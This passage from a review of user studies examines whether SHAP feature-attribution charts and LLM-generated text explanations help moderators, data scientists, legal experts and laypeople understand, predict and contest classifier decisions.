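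Across all the conditions, people switched in 48% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% when the AI was wrong and they were right. Among people with AI experience who saw bar charts, the figures were 53% and 59%, so the charts did not help this group distinguish good advice from bad. Final accuracy across all participants was 72.3%, up from 65.5% for their first choices but no better than always following the AI.

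Many participants barely looked at the explanations. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that task, and people generally spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. If moderators behave the same way, a chart will do little to help them catch mistakes that the classifier also makes.

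### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can test whether explanations help people who check models by asking them to predict the model's output for a new input, which is called forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do when the input changes.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. They compared five explanation methods on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. The methods included LIME, which works in a similar way to SHAP, but not SHAP itself. Participants predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They saw a balance of cases that the model got right and wrong, so they could not do well by guessing the true answer.

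LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of 71%. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by one point, a gain indistinguishable from zero. None of the other methods clearly helped on either dataset. Only one method, which compares an input with typical examples, clearly improved counterfactual simulation.

The result for LIME on tabular data is encouraging but uncertain. About four people took each combination of method and dataset, so a couple of unusually able students could have produced it. It is also the best of ten comparisons, with a p-value of 0.014. If none of the methods worked, the smallest of ten independent p-values would be that low or lower about 13% of the time.

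If the finding holds, the gain on tabular data is more relevant than the failure on film reviews to classifiers with hand-designed features, because these classifiers also receive a row of named values. But the validator would have to predict from that row. Someone who predicts from the post itself must first estimate its sentiment score and type-token ratio, and the explanation doesn't help with that. Weerts and colleagues also mention an earlier forward-simulation experiment in which SHAP significantly improved people's predictions.

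Amarasinghe and colleagues object that people rarely need to predict a model's output in practice. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and co-authors in which people's success at this task did not indicate how useful explanations were for real decisions. This is a good reason not to use simulation results to choose charts for moderators. The objection is weaker for validators, who need to anticipate what a classifier will do with posts it hasn't seen.

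Some researchers now use language models instead of people to predict the classifier's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make their predictions without using the explanations. If a language model can work out the classifier's answer from the post alone, its success is no evidence that the explanation was informative. These tests are therefore a poor substitute for repeating Hase and Bansal's experiment with more people and with SHAP.

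### Finding a shortcut nobody mentioned

People who check models also look for shortcuts, such as a classifier recognising news outlets instead of misinformation. This is harder when they don't know what the shortcut might be. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial cues in training data to be certain which models relied on them. They tested whether three types of explanation, including feature attributions, revealed the cue to someone who had not been told about it.

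The explanations were ineffective at revealing a model's shortcuts, especially when these relied on cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not. Someone checking the model could therefore miss a real shortcut and waste time investigating one that the model does not use.

Hand-designed features make some cues easier to find, because each bar in the SHAP chart has a name. But the name doesn't explain why the feature predicts the label. Suppose the abusive posts in a dataset came from a collection whose creators had removed most of the punctuation. The chart would show a large bar for punctuation, and a validator might conclude that abusive people punctuate carelessly. To find the real cause, the validator would have to look at how the posts were collected.

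*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation does this. A high score would mean that the explanations contain signs of the cue, but a person would still have to notice those signs and interpret them correctly.

People who build models can misread SHAP charts even when they know the tool. Kaur and co-authors (2020) found that data scientists trusted charts they had misread. Misplaced trust is more worrying than confusion, because a confused data scientist might ask for help or run another check.

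A newer, partly overlapping study, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), gave ten novices and ten machine-learning experts a tool that produces three kinds of explanation without programming. Sixteen of the 20 managed to generate and analyse a KernelSHAP explanation, compared with 18 and 20 for two simpler methods that describe the whole model. Participants strongly agreed that the explanations were useful and accurate, and novices tended to rate them higher than experts did.

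These ratings are consistent with Kaur and co-authors' finding that people can trust a chart they misread. A participant who can't check a SHAP value independently can judge only whether it looks plausible. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but everyone in the study had explanations, so there was no comparison group to support this. A better test would put a known error in the data, such as a feature that reveals the label, and compare how many people find it with and without SHAP.

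### What legal experts made of the plots

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether common explanation methods would help people use that right. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about a bank that had used a random forest to refuse a loan, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

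All nine saw a SHAP plot describing the whole model. They generally found it unhelpful for understanding the decision, largely because it contained nothing about the individual customer. One expert suspected that the plot was misleading about how moving money between accounts would affect an application, a kind of effect that an average SHAP value can't show.

Eight of the experts also saw SHAP plots for the customer's own case. Their opinions ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". They disagreed about whether an ordinary customer would understand the plots and whether the plots would help someone contest the decision. One argued that customers would at least know where to inquire further. The experts agreed more that the plots were inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

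This last judgement seems right, and better plots would not change it. A SHAP value can show that a customer's age lowered a score, but not whether the law allows the bank to use age. Similarly, if a platform removes a user's post, a chart might show that negative sentiment contributed 0.30, but the user needs to know which rule the platform says the post broke, and whether it did.

The experts answered similarly whether the model was right or had wrongly classed the customer as high-risk. The study had too few participants to show what lawyers in general think, but State and colleagues wanted considered opinions rather than a representative sample.

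### Adding a written explanation

Several of the legal experts wanted written explanations. One wrote that "a plain written text instead of the plot would probably be more intelligible". Language models can now produce such text. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a tool that sends GPT-4o the SHAP values and plots, along with descriptions of the features and the model's purpose, and prompts it to write an explanation suited to the reader.

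They tested it on a model that predicts liver disease, with five laypeople and two doctors. Participants rated how well they understood three versions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | SHAP plot only | Plot and generic text | Plot and text with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The laypeople's ratings roughly doubled but ended only slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctors' ratings rose less, and they preferred short explanations. But the study measured only how well people felt they understood. The laypeople's average confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8. A few questions would have been enough to test whether they had, such as what the base value means or whether lowering a certain blood value would lower the prediction.

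Generated text can also introduce errors. During development, GPT's explanations sometimes mixed up the model's average output and its prediction for the patient, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of both to the prompt. Their published example still has a less obvious problem. The text explains that one enzyme raised the predicted risk, then adds that the patient's high level might be due to alcohol use, which nothing in the SHAP values supports. If the same tool were used on posts, it might turn a high SHAP value for pronouns into a remark about the author's self-absorption, and a moderator could not tell which part came from the classifier.

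Spillner and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of how written explanations affect decisions, because some participants read SHAP values as text. Of these, people without experience of AI switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with experience of AI were more selective, switching 37% of the time when it was wrong and 51% when it was right, but they also rejected correct advice about half the time.

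Short sentences derived directly from SHAP values only restate the chart, so they avoid invented causes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included such sentences with all eight versions of SHAP, and none of the versions reliably improved accuracy.
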